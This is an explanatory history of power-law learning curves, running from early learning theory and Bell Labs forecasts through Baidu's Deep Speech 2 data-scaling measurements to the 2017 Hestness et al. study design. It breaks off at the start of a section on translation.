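# Baidu's power-law learning curves for speech, translation, language and images, 2015 to 2017

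## Learning curves and what was known about them before 2015

Between 2014 and 2017, researchers at the Silicon Valley AI Lab of Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured how the error of neural networks falls as the amount of training data grows. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are tuned on examples during training. The lab published its first measurement in December 2015, for the speech recognizer Deep Speech 2. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) reported measurements for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech. They found a power law in all four fields: each time the data grew by a fixed factor, the error shrank by a fixed factor. OpenAI's better-known "scaling laws" of 2020 have the same mathematical form.

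Theorists derived power-law learning curves for idealized learning machines in the early 1990s, and engineers at Bell Labs used one to forecast how well a digit recognizer would perform.

### Learning curves and training curves

A learning curve plots error on unseen data against the amount of training data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), a review of the field, defines the error at each training set size as a trained model's expected error on new data from the same source, averaged over all the training sets of that size that might have been drawn at random. The averaging matters because a single small training set can give an unusually high or low error by chance. In practice, experimenters average over a few random subsets or use only one.

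Many people also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training time, meaning the number of steps or passes over the data. A single training run produces that whole plot. A learning curve in the sense used here takes far more compute, because each point is a separate, finished run on a different amount of data. The confusion goes back at least to 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt used "learning curves" to mean plots of error against training time for his perceptron, an early neural network. Viering and Loog reserve the name "training curve" for such plots, and Hestness and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote.

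### Measures of error

Training error is the error on the examples the model trained on. Validation error is the error on examples held back from training, and experimenters use it to compare models and choose settings. Generalization error is the expected error on new data from the same source. Experimenters can't measure it exactly, so they estimate it from the error on a large validation set.

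The usual measure for speech is word error rate, which is the number of words the recognizer substitutes, inserts or deletes, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a recognizer turns "the cat sat down" into "the cat sat town", it has substituted one word in four, so its word error rate is 25%. Character error rate is the same measure applied to characters. In this example, one of 16 characters is wrong, counting spaces, so the character error rate is about 6%.

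Cross-entropy loss is a finer measure for models that output probabilities. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model scores 0 if it gives the correct answer a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gives it a probability of one half, and ln 1,000, or about 6.9, if it assigns equal probability to 1,000 possible answers.

### The power law

The formula that runs through all of this work is

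error = α × m^β + γ

where m is the number of training examples. The exponent β is negative and sets how fast the error falls as data grows (Hestness and colleagues write it β_g). The offset α sets the height of the curve. A better model with the same exponent has a lower α, so its error is smaller by the same proportion at every data size. The constant γ is a floor that more data cannot remove.

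Leave out the floor for a moment and take logarithms of both sides:

log(error) = log α + β × log m

This is the equation of a straight line with slope β. A power law is therefore a straight line on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios, and one can find the exponent by measuring the slope with a ruler.

If α = 10 and β = −0.5, the error with 10,000 examples is 10 / √10,000, or 10%. It falls to 5% with 40,000 examples and 2.5% with 160,000, so each halving takes four times as much data. In general, halving the error takes 2^(1/|β|) times as much data, so small differences between exponents close to zero make very large differences in the amount of data needed. The factor is 2 for an exponent of −1 and about 20,000 for −0.07, which is near the shallow end of what Baidu later measured.

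Fitting a power law without a floor can give an exponent that is too shallow. Suppose α = 1, β = −0.5 and γ = 0.05. Going from 100 examples to 400 lowers the error from 15% to 10%, and going on to 1,600 lowers it only to 7.5%. The part of the error above the floor halves each time. On log-log axes, a straight line through the first two points has a slope of about −0.29, and one through the last two has a slope of about −0.21, although the true exponent is −0.5 throughout. Viering and Loog advise allowing for a nonzero floor on many problems.

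Such a floor can have two causes. A model of fixed size may run out of capacity, in which case a larger model would reach a lower error. The other cause is irreducible error, which remains for any model with any amount of data. It includes the Bayes error, which even a perfect predictor would make because the input does not fully determine the answer, and the error added by mislabeled examples.

The formula also fails when m is very small. As m approaches zero, m^β grows without limit, but no sensible model does worse than guessing. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) note in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* that guessing gives an error of (N − 1)/N on a task with N equally common classes. Real curves start on a plateau at that error, and a power law can hold only at larger m.

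### Worst-case bounds

Learning theorists first approached the curve from above, by proving limits that the error could not exceed. The simplest such proof assumes a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and labels without noise. Consider a wrong rule with error ε. It agrees with one random example with probability 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the list has F rules, the chance that any rule with error above ε survives all m examples is at most F × e^(−εm). Set that chance to a small number δ and solve for ε:

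ε = ln(F/δ) / m

With a million rules and δ = 1%, a thousand examples guarantee an error below about 1.8%, and two thousand guarantee an error below about 0.9%. The bound is a power law in the number of examples, with exponent −1.

Networks with continuous parameters have infinitely many candidate rules, so Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the number of rules with another measure of a class's richness. The VC dimension d of a class of models is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have d = 3, because a line can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues summarize the resulting bounds for a learner that minimizes training error in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. Apart from logarithmic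 factors, if the class contains the true rule, the generalization error after m training examples is at most about d/m, which has an exponent of −1. Otherwise it is at most the error of the best model in the class plus about √(d/m), a term with an exponent of −0.5.

These bounds hold for any data source and any true rule, and no bound that general can be much tighter. Because they are so general, they predict little about a particular learning curve. Viering and Loog point out that the worst data source may differ at each value of m, whereas a learning curve belongs to one fixed source. The curve has to stay below the bound but may fall much faster. The bounds also guarantee nothing when m is smaller than d. Haussler and colleagues cite such a case, experiments on handwritten digits in which networks did well with considerably fewer examples than weights.

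Theory also allows curves that fall more slowly. The VC bounds concern the gap to the best model in the class, which may itself be poor. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) note that for any learning method, there is a fixed data distribution on which its error approaches that of the best possible predictor of any kind arbitrarily slowly. Any claim about a typical exponent must therefore rest on assumptions about the problem.

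### Amari's average curves

Physicists and mathematicians made such assumptions and calculated the average curve itself. In *Four Types of Learning Curves*, Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992) studied a machine that makes yes-or-no decisions after seeing m examples from a "teacher", and found four kinds of behavior for large m.

| Teacher and machine | Error for large m | Data to halve the error |
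|---|---|---|
| Noise-free teacher, one correct setting of the parameters | a/m | 2 times |
| Noise-free teacher, a whole region of correct settings | a/m² | 1.4 times |
| Noisy teacher, deterministic machine | a/√m | 4 times |
| Noisy teacher, machine that answers at random with learned probabilities | c + a/m | 2 times, for the part above c |

A simple example makes the first two rows plausible. A machine must learn one cutoff, such as the temperature at which an alarm trips. With m noise-free examples spread evenly over the range, the nearest examples on either side of the true cutoff are roughly 1/m of the range apart. The machine can err only on new cases inside that gap, so its error falls as 1/m. In a second version, temperatures between 50 and 60 degrees never occur and the true cutoff lies between them, so any cutoff in that interval is correct. A machine that picks at random among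 the cutoffs that fit its examples lands outside the interval with a probability of order 1/m, and when it does, it errs on only about 1/m of new cases. Multiplying the two gives an average error of order 1/m².

The table is based on the assumptions that the number of parameters stays fixed while the data grows without limit and, in the noise-free rows, that the machine can get everything right. The derivation also uses the annealed approximation, a shortcut from statistical physics that replaces an average too hard to compute with an easier one. Viering and Loog describe a two-dimensional problem in which the true curve is 2/(3m) and the approximation gives 1/m, which has the right exponent but an offset that is 50% too high.

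For cross-entropy loss the results were sharper. Amari's *A universal theorem on learning curves* of 1993 proves that for noise-free two-class machines the loss falls as d/m, where d is now the number of adjustable parameters, whatever the architecture. With noise, Amari and Murata, in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, derived a pair of mirror-image formulas:

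generalization error = H₀ + d/(2m)

training error = H₀ − d/(2m)

H₀ is the irreducible error, and d is simply the number of parameters if the model family contains the true model. A network with 1,000 parameters trained on 10,000 examples should have an error 0.05 above H₀, and ten times the data should reduce that gap to 0.005.

In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, Müller, Finke and colleagues, including Amari, used a parallel supercomputer to test whether real networks behaved this way. They generated data from one small network and trained a second network of identical design on it, so the second network could represent the true function exactly. For a network of 108 parameters, the formula predicts a slope of 54 when error is plotted against 1/m, and they measured 57. For a larger network of 212 parameters, they measured 104 against a predicted 106. But the law appeared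 only with thousands of examples, well over ten per parameter. Below that range the error fell faster than 1/m, and with a few hundred examples the curve had a distinct knee. Larger networks needed more examples before the law held, approaching the practical maximum of 32,768. They called these curves "scaling laws" and left a test on a real application for later work.

### Where −0.5 comes from

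The slowest of Amari's exponents comes from noise averaging out. Hestness and colleagues show this in an appendix with a very simple learning problem, estimating a coin's bias by counting how its flips land.

Flip a fair coin n times and count k heads. The model's estimate of the probability of heads is k/n, the truth is 1/2, and the error is |k/n − 1/2|. There are 2^n equally likely sequences of flips, and C(n, k) of them contain exactly k heads, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. The expected error is therefore

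E = (1/2^n) × Σ C(n, k) × |k/n − 1/2|, summed over k from 0 to n.

Too many heads and too few are equally likely, so one can sum over the lower half only and double the result. Take n even:

E = (2/2^n) × Σ C(n, k) × (1/2 − k/n), summed over k from 0 to n/2.

Two facts about binomial coefficients finish the sum. The coefficients up to the middle one add up to half of 2^n plus half the middle coefficient. And (k/n) × C(n, k) equals C(n − 1, k − 1), so the second part of the sum is exactly a quarter of 2^n. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

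E = C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1)

For two flips this gives 2/8, or 0.25, which is easy to confirm by hand: two of the four sequences give an error of 0.5 and two give none. For large n, Stirling's approximation for factorials puts the middle coefficient at about 2^n × √(2/(πn)), and so

E ≈ 1/√(2πn)

This is a power law with exponent −0.5 and offset 1/√(2π), about 0.4. The expected error is 4 percentage points after 100 flips and 2 after 400.

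Hestness and colleagues note that the argument extends to weighted coins. But the exponent depends on the error measure. For a fair coin, the expected *squared* error of the same estimate is exactly 1/(4n), which has exponent −1. Exponents from different tasks are therefore safe to compare only if the tasks use the same error measure.

### Curves from real data

Corinna Cortes and her colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories had many candidate network designs to compare, but training one on their full database of handwritten digits took about three weeks. Picking the best design on a small subset is risky, because learning curves can cross. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) proposed fitting each design's curve on small training sets and extrapolating to the full set.

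They modeled test error as a + b/m^α and training error as a − b/m^α, where α is the size of the exponent, not the offset. Both errors approach the same floor a from opposite sides, much as in Amari and Murata's formulas. The two errors add up to the constant 2a, and their difference is a pure power law. On logarithmic axes, the sum and the difference are both straight lines, which give the floor, the offset and the exponent.

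Cortes and colleagues first tested a simple linear classifier that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Fits on up to 2,560 images predicted its learning curve out to about 15,000 images very well. A harder test used an enlarged version of LeNet, Bell Labs' multi-layer digit recognizer. After training on 12,000 images, the new network was clearly going to outperform the old one, but it was unclear by how much. An extrapolation from three data points predicted that its error at 60,000 images would be less than half that of the old network. The researchers then ran the full training, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

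Their exponents fell between −0.5 and −1, in line with the theory of the time. They also found that harder tasks, as judged by the height of the floor, had shallower exponents, which theory had not predicted. They suspected that the limited number of inputs to the classifier was the cause. The work is thin evidence for a general law because it covers only one kind of data. For the multi-layer forecast, they also had to fit three unknowns to results from three training-set sizes, so the only test of that forecast is a single measurement at five times the data. They did show that a forecast of this kind could work on a real system and save weeks.

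Other researchers compared rival formulas, with mixed results. According to Viering and Loog's survey, Frey and Fisher found that a power law fitted decision trees best on 12 of 14 datasets, and Kolachina and colleagues preferred it for machine translation across 30 settings. In another study of decision trees, at least one simple formula fitted well on 86 of 121 datasets. The best fit was an exponential in 64 cases and a power law with a floor in 13, though the study did not test extrapolation. Exponential curves can also be derived in theory. For example, if two equally common classes lie far apart, a learner that copies the label of the nearest training example misclassifies a new example only when all m training examples came from the other class, which has probability 2^(−m).

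The largest experiment of the period used text. Banko and Brill, at Microsoft Research, wanted a better grammar checker. Their 2001 paper, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied the task of choosing between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they could assemble a billion words of training data, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem. They trained four simple learners on increasingly large portions of this data and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

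Banko and Brill found that accuracy was still rising at a billion words, a surprise because their own earlier curve had seemed to flatten out at one million. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, they reported that a trivial learner that only counted neighboring words, when trained on ten million words, beat every rival trained on one million. The same learner was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion. Pure power-law curves with a common exponent never cross, so these learners cannot have differed in offset alone.

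Banko and Brill also sorted a sample of the errors that one learner still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of cases, the word that would have identified the right answer had never appeared in the training text, so more data might have helped. In 42%, the surrounding words available to the learner were not enough to determine the answer, so no amount of training data would have helped.

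Banko and Brill described their curves as "log-linear", meaning that accuracy rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data. They did not fit a power law, which is a different formula. A log-linear trend cannot continue forever because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Hestness and colleagues later judged that the errors appeared to follow a power law, but they based this on Banko and Brill's plot. Banko and Brill studied only one task, used no multi-layer networks, and gave no equation for predicting the next point.

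## 2014 to 2015: Deep Speech 2 measures error against hours of speech

Banko and Brill had a billion words of data but only simple learners, and Cortes and colleagues trained a multi-layer network on only 60,000 images. Baidu's Silicon Valley lab had both large networks and a great deal of data. Its first big project was to build a better speech recognizer for the company's search engine.

### The Silicon Valley lab

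Baidu (2014) announced in May 2014 that Andrew Ng would become its chief scientist and run its research labs, two in Beijing and a new one in Sunnyvale, California. Ng taught machine learning at Stanford and had founded Google's team for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on the new lab and a development office on the same floor. Ng wanted 70 researchers and engineers in the lab by the end of 2015.

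Several of Ng's first hires were experts in fast computing. Adam Coates, the lab's director, had led a Stanford team that roughly matched a famous Google network for $20,000, a fiftieth of the original cost. The team used ordinary graphics chips, or GPUs, which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Bryan Catanzaro had worked with Coates on such systems while at Nvidia, which makes GPUs. In December 2015, The Next Platform, a trade publication, described Catanzaro as the lab's first employee after Ng and Coates. Greg Diamos, another early member, had a doctorate in computer engineering.

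Dario Amodei, a biophysicist, joined in November 2014. He had recorded signals from the retina at Princeton and studied proteins around tumors at Stanford. Diamos recalls in Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) that the team did not know what to do with an application from a biologist. Diamos then read some of Amodei's code and urged the others to hire him.

The lab's leaders already believed that scale mattered. In September 2015, Ng said in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015) that much of the progress in machine learning came from more computing power and more data, which he called "an unpopular opinion in academia". He compared the computers to a rocket's engine and the data to its fuel, since a rocket needs both a big engine and a lot of fuel to reach orbit.

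### The first Deep Speech

Most speech recognizers of the time were chains of separately engineered parts. Typically, one part turned sound into numerical features, another matched the features to phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), and a third used a pronouncing dictionary to assemble the phonemes into words. In *Deep Speech* (December 2014), Hannun, Case and colleagues replaced most of the chain with a single neural network that converted sound into letters.

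The network had five hidden layers, only one of which was recurrent, meaning that it passed information from one moment of the recording to the next. Hannun and colleagues kept the design simple so that it would run fast on several GPUs. They trained their largest models on more than 7,000 hours of transcribed speech, including 5,000 hours that Baidu had collected from 9,600 speakers. On a standard test of telephone conversations, a version trained on 2,300 hours had a word error rate of 16.0%, compared with 18.4% for the best earlier published system.

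Hannun and colleagues also reported an error of 25.9% on the same test for a version trained on only 300 hours. The two results make a crude learning curve with a slope of −0.24 on logarithmic axes, close to the slope the lab reported a year later. But the systems differed in more than the amount of training data, since the 300-hour system was a single network and the 2,300-hour system averaged the outputs of four slightly larger networks.

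Amodei had only just arrived, and he is named in the acknowledgments. The next paper, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), has 34 authors, and he comes first because they are listed alphabetically.

### What Amodei and Diamos remember

The accounts of how the lab noticed a regularity come from interviews that Amodei and Diamos gave about nine to eleven years later, after scaling had become famous.

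In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he had begun with the simplest experiments he could think of. He added layers to the recurrent network, trained it for longer, and tried adding new data and repeating it fewer times. He saw "very consistent patterns" but assumed they were specific to speech. He attributed the discovery partly to luck, because the lab had asked him and his colleagues to build the best recognizer they could, with plenty of data and GPUs, whereas a young academic would have needed a clever new idea.

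He gave a similar account to another podcaster, Lex Fridman, in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He had thought of data and model size as "independent dials that you could turn", and the recognizer improved as he increased both and trained for longer. He added that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days" and that he and his colleagues had only an informal sense of the trend.

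Diamos credits the first plot to Jesse Engel, a materials scientist at the lab. In a 2024 Nutanix podcast, *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers*, he recalled that Engel trained the system again and again with different values for all its settings. One of these sweeps produced a plot in which accuracy rose with the amount of data and the size of the network, along a curve that a simple formula could fit. Diamos later took charge of about 40 researchers and had them spend roughly a year trying to reproduce the effect, which led to the 2017 study.

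These memories are reasonably consistent, and *Deep Speech 2* does list Engel as an author, but they are less reliable on details. Diamos dates the 2017 paper to 2016 and describes the formula as having one parameter, although a power law has at least two. Documents from the time also qualify Amodei's recollection that he came upon the idea as a newcomer. Ng was telling reporters much the same thing in 2015, and Hannun and colleagues had ended their 2014 paper by predicting further gains from more computing power and larger datasets. The lab already commonly believed in the benefits of scale, and *Deep Speech 2* contributed a way to quantify them.

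### How Deep Speech 2 works

The input to Deep Speech 2 is a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that gives the strength of each frequency band in each short slice of time. The first layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the grid to detect local patterns wherever they occur. They also skip some positions, which shortens the sequence and reduces computation in later layers.

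Up to seven recurrent layers follow. Each passes through the recording both forward and backward, so its output at any moment can depend on the sounds before and after. At each time step, a final stage assigns a probability to every possible character. In English these are the 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no character. Some versions use pairs of letters instead. The Mandarin version has about 6,000 possible characters.

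A transcript gives the words but not when the speaker uttered each letter. Deep Speech 2 therefore trains its network with a loss function called connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, which adds up the probabilities of all the possible timings. For example, in a recording of three time steps, five sequences reduce to the word "at" when repeated letters are merged and blanks, written "–", are then removed: aat, att, –at, a–t and at–. The probability of each sequence is the product of its three character probabilities. If the untrained network gives a, t and the blank a probability of 1/3 each at every step, each sequence has a probability of 1/27, so the word has a probability of 5/27 and the loss is −ln(5/27), or about 1.7. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this loss.

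The finished recognizer also uses a separate language model, which rates how plausible a string of words is. Baidu built the English one from 250 million lines of web text. The recognizer searches for the transcript with the best score, which is a weighted combination of the network's probability, the language model's probability and the number of words.

The new network was much deeper than the old one. Amodei and colleagues argued that a network with a single recurrent layer could not exploit thousands of hours of speech. With the number of parameters fixed at 38 million, going from one recurrent layer to seven lowered the best word error rate from 13.55% to 9.52%. The final system had an error rate of 13.59% on an internal test of varied and difficult speech, compared with 24.01% for the first Deep Speech. On three of four tests of clearly read speech, it made fewer errors than the human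 transcribers Baidu hired for comparison.

### Why training speed mattered

Each full-size training run of Deep Speech 2 required tens of exaFLOPs, or tens of billions of billions of arithmetic operations. A single GPU would take three to six weeks to complete one run.

The lab's engineers cut this to three to five days by spreading each run over 8 or 16 GPUs. Each GPU processed its share of a batch of recordings and calculated how the parameters should change. The GPUs then pooled their results before the next batch. The engineers wrote their own pooling program because the standard one was much slower. They also moved the CTC calculation onto the GPUs, which saved 95 minutes on every pass through the English data. With 16 GPUs, the system sustained about 50 teraFLOP/s, or 50 trillion operations per second, roughly half of the chips' theoretical maximum.

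At that speed, it became practical to measure a learning curve. The lab trained on 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of its data. If every run makes the same number of passes over its data, training time is proportional to the amount of data, and the five runs together take as long as 1.81 full runs. That is roughly five to nine days on the lab's system, compared with five to eleven weeks on one GPU. The lab could also do several runs at once, because its cluster had more than 100 machines, according to The Next Platform.

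### The data experiment

The full English training set held 11,940 hours of speech in about 8 million short recordings. About 8,600 hours came from Baidu's own collections and the rest from four public ones. Amodei and colleagues drew random subsets and trained the same network on each. It had two convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers and 68 million parameters. They allowed up to 20 passes through the data but usually stopped earlier, based on the error on held-out recordings.

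Deep Speech 2 measures error on two sets of 2,048 recordings each. The regular set was mostly clear, read speech. The noisy set came from a public competition on recognizing speech in places such as buses and cafés. Each slope in the table is calculated on logarithmic axes between that row and the one above it, and does not appear in the paper.

| Hours of training speech | Word error, regular set | Slope | Word error, noisy set | Slope |
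|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | | 50.97% | |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | −0.33 | 22.99% | −0.35 |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | −0.24 | 20.41% | −0.17 |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | −0.22 | 15.90% | −0.27 |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | −0.17 | 13.59% | −0.23 |

Amodei and colleagues concluded that word error "decreases with a power law" on both sets, by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. A fall of 40% leaves 60% of the error, so the exponent is the base-10 logarithm of 0.6, or −0.22, and halving the error takes about 23 times as much data. Error falls far more slowly here than in the classical theory or the digit recognizers at Bell Labs, where the exponents were −0.5 to −1.

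Deep Speech 2 also reports that errors were about 60% higher on the noisy set than on the regular set at every amount of training data, and infers that more data helped both equally. The excess varies between 61% and 75%, with no steady trend until the last two increases in training data. Two power laws with the same exponent but different offsets would produce roughly this pattern.

The 40% figure applies to only part of the curve. From 1,200 to 12,000 hours, error fell by 39% on the regular set and 41% on the noisy set. From 120 to 1,200 hours, it fell by 53% and 55%. Extending the −0.22 line backward from the regular result at 12,000 hours gives an error of 23.5% at 120 hours, well below the measured 29.2%. The slope on the regular set also gets shallower with each increase in data. Halving the error would take about eight times the data at the first slope and about 60 times at the last.

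### How much five points can show

On logarithmic axes, the best straight line through the five regular results has a slope of −0.27. The measured errors differ from this line by up to 7% and follow a curve, lying above the line at both ends and below it at 1,200 and 2,400 hours.

A power law with a floor fits much better. The formula

error = 5.6 + 2.84 × s^(−0.46)

where error is in percent and s is the share of the full data, comes within about 0.1 percentage points of all five regular results. Its exponent is more than twice as steep as −0.22. But the floor and the exponent can trade off against each other. A floor of 6.35 with an exponent of exactly −0.5, the classical value, misses none of the five results by more than about 0.2 points. The regular set probably contains around 30,000 words, which fixes an error rate near 8% only to within a few tenths of a point, so these fits are hard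 to tell apart.

Over the range that Baidu measured, a shallow exponent without a floor summarizes the upper half of the curve fairly well, and a classical exponent with a floor describes the whole curve. Their forecasts are very different. With ten times more data, or 120,000 hours, the −0.22 line predicts an error of 5.1%, and the formula above, which includes the floor, predicts 6.6%. With a hundred times more, the predictions are 3.0% and 5.9%. Baidu had no larger dataset to check them against.

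The noisy results fit a curve less closely. A formula with a floor of 8.8 and an exponent of −0.47 matches the results at 120, 1,200 and 12,000 hours but misses the one at 2,400 by 1.4 points. Some of this scatter may be unrelated to the amount of data. In another experiment, Amodei and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter network on the full data. Its error on the regular set was 8.44%, almost the same as the 68-million-parameter network's 8.46%, but its error on the noisy set was 15.09%, against 13.59%. Small differences in design, such as a third convolutional layer, can evidently shift the noisy result by more than a point.

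The language model also makes the exponent harder to interpret. Baidu reduced the hours of speech but not the language model's text, so even the recognizer trained on 120 hours could draw on 250 million lines of English. In a separate comparison, the language model cut a weak network's word error by 48%, from 27.79% to 14.39%, but a stronger network's by only 36%, from 14.93% to 9.52%. If it also helped most where the networks had the least data, it made the curve shallower than it would have been without a language model.

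### Larger models

The 70-million-parameter network was part of a test of model size, in which Amodei and colleagues widened the layers and trained on the full data each time. They used both simple recurrent layers and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have extra controls over what the network keeps from one moment to the next.

| Parameters | Recurrent layers | Word error, regular set | Word error, noisy set |
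|---|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 3 GRU | 10.59% | 21.38% |
| 38 million | 3 GRU | 9.06% | 17.07% |
| 70 million | 3 GRU | 8.54% | 15.98% |
| 70 million | 7 simple | 8.44% | 15.09% |
| 100 million | 3 GRU | 7.78% | 14.17% |
| 100 million | 7 simple | 7.73% | 13.06% |

Making the GRU networks 5.6 times larger lowered the error by 27% on the regular set and 34% on the noisy one. On logarithmic axes, the average slopes against the number of parameters are about −0.18 and −0.24. Amodei and colleagues did not claim a power law here, and the slope is uneven. On the regular set it is −0.21 from 18 to 38 million parameters, −0.10 from 38 to 70 million and −0.26 from 70 to 100 million. The error was still falling at 100 million, the largest size they tried, and they chose the simple-layer network of that size as their final English system.

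### Was the model full?

One explanation for the bend in the learning curve, suggested by the size test, is that a network of 68 million parameters may have been too small to learn fully from 12,000 hours of speech. English speakers in the training data produced about 14 characters per second, so 120 hours contain about 6 million characters and 12,000 hours about 600 million. The network therefore had about 11 parameters per character at 120 hours, but only one for every nine characters at 12,000 hours. A larger model did better on the 12,000 hours, with the 100-million-parameter network reaching an error rate of 7.73%.

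But limited model capacity can't easily explain the largest change in slope, which comes near 1,200 hours, when the network still had about one parameter per character. The noisy results also count against this explanation. If the network had been reaching its capacity, the error curves should have flattened on both sets, but the noisy set's slope over the last doubling of data, −0.23, is the same as its average since 1,200 hours.

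The first slope may look too steep because the error at 120 hours was too high. A network with 11 parameters per character can easily memorize its training recordings, and a smaller one might have done better with so little data. The 120-hour network also had few chances to improve. With batches of 512 recordings, the lab's standard setting, 20 passes through 1% of the data allow only about 3,100 updates to the parameters, compared with more than 300,000 for the full set. Early stopping limits the harm from memorizing, but it can't make up for too few updates.

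A third possibility is that no model could have removed the floor. This seems less likely for a floor as high as 6%. Amodei and colleagues reported that mistakes in their reference transcripts rarely exceeded 1%, and their final system scored 3.60% and 4.98% on two other sets of read speech, though those recordings may have been easier.

To separate these explanations, the lab would have had to train small and large networks at every data size. If the larger network lowered the error by the same proportion at every size, only the offset would change. If it helped only at 12,000 hours, the 68-million-parameter network was running out of capacity. Amodei and colleagues tested one model on different amounts of data and compared different models on one dataset, but did not vary both together, as Hestness and colleagues did in 2017.

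### Hours or voices

Amodei and colleagues suggested that the number of different "contexts" (speakers, background noises, surroundings and microphones) mattered as much as the number of hours of speech. They expected error to fall much faster with the number of speakers than with the number of randomly sampled hours, but they did not have the labels to check.

Random sampling could hardly have tested the idea. Baidu's collection of 5,000 hours from 9,600 speakers averages about 31 minutes per person, or some 350 recordings of average length. A random 1% sample would keep three or four recordings per person on average and, if everyone contributed equally, lose only about 3% of the speakers. The experiment therefore cut the hours in such a collection a hundredfold but kept nearly all the speakers. A company that collected 100 times more speech would normally record many new people as well,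 so its error might fall faster than the measured curve.

The first Deep Speech paper contains some indirect support. Hannun and colleagues trained one network on 5,000 hours of speech and another on the same 5,000 hours with artificial background noise added. On clean recordings the two had similar errors of 9.2% and 9.0%. On noisy recordings, training with added noise cut the error from 28.7% to 22.6%, a relative drop of 21%. At an exponent of −0.22, a drop of that size would take nearly three times as much speech. The noisy test set had only 100 recordings, from 10 speakers, and the experiment varied the noise rather than the voices.

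## 2017: how the Baidu team measured learning curves, with translation as the first case

Two years after Deep Speech 2, Joel Hestness and eight co-authors at the Silicon Valley lab varied data and model size together to find the best network at every data size. The practical question was whether a company can predict what it will gain from more data before collecting it.

Hestness and colleagues described three ways to improve a deep learning system: finding a better network design, collecting more data and using more computing power. Better designs depend on what they called "unreliable epiphany". Baidu's announcement of the study, republished by ETF Trends, adds that a breakthrough can take weeks or months of testing. Data and computers are easier to plan for because a company can buy them, but it needs to know how steep the learning curve is to judge whether they are worth buying.

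### The procedure

For each field, the team chose a model design that recent papers had shown to be among the best on a large dataset. They considered a dataset large if a hundredth or a thousandth of it would still be enough to compare designs usefully. They first reproduced the published results, which gave them some assurance that their own version worked properly.

They then shuffled the dataset and cut it into shards of about 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on of the full set. Without shuffling, a small shard might contain only one kind of example, and the error of a model trained on it would reflect that as well as the shard's size. Doubling the shard size each time spaces the points evenly on a logarithmic axis. The shards spanned two to three orders of magnitude, which gives roughly 8 to 11 points per curve.

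The team tested all the models in a field on the same validation set, whatever the size of the shard they were trained on. The set shared no examples with any shard, and it had to be big enough that luck had little effect on the score. The team measured a shard's size by counting only the data that the model used. For example, their character-level language models cut off sequences after 150 characters, so they did not count the text after that point.

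The team next removed regularization, techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. One of them, weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly toward zero during training. This limits what a network can learn even though its number of parameters stays the same, so removing it makes the parameter count a better guide to capacity. It also makes overfitting easier to see. A network overfits when its training error keeps falling but its validation error starts to rise. The team looked for the smallest network that could overfit each shard, since overfitting showed that the network had enough parameters for the data. If even the published model could not overfit the full dataset, they used less data.

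The team first searched for the best model on the smallest shard, where training takes little compute. They trained networks with many combinations of depth and width, a method known as grid search, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They also established a best model for the largest shard. Then they worked upward through the shards in between, using the best size on one shard to project a likely size for the next so that they didn't have to search every possible size on every shard. They usually assumed that the model should grow in proportion to the data or more slowly. For each shard, they trained a random selection of candidates based on the projection and again kept the best.

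In most cases they also varied the batch size and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. The best values depend on the amount of data, and a poor choice can make a good model look bad. Sometimes they repeated a run with a different random starting point.

Finally, the team plotted the lowest validation error for each shard on logarithmic axes and measured the slope. They required the error to be a sum or plain average over individual predictions, such as single words or characters, because they thought this affected how regular the curves were. It was often not the quantity the network minimized in training.

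### Fifty years of GPU time

Hestness and colleagues applied this procedure to six models in four fields. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, equivalent to 100 GPUs running for six months.

Most of the computation in such a study goes to the largest shards. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), a follow-up paper on hardware needs, reports that the arithmetic needed per training example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. For translation, it reports that the number of parameters grows as m^0.68, where m is the amount of training data. One pass through the data therefore takes computation proportional to m × m^0.68, or m^1.68, and each doubling of the data multiplies the computation by 3.2. If the team trained one model per shard for the same number of passes, the two largest shards would take about 90% of the total.

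The longest runs lasted six weeks, so trying ten settings for one of them would take more than a year of GPU time. Memory was an even more common obstacle. The largest models often did not fit on a GPU when trained on the largest datasets, and using several GPUs would have required major changes to the software. Rosenfeld and colleagues later called the amount of computation "prohibitive", because the team had to search through models at full scale just to show that the power law existed. These limits also meant that the team could do the least tuning at the large end of each curve, the part that matters most for a forecast.

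### Translating German into English

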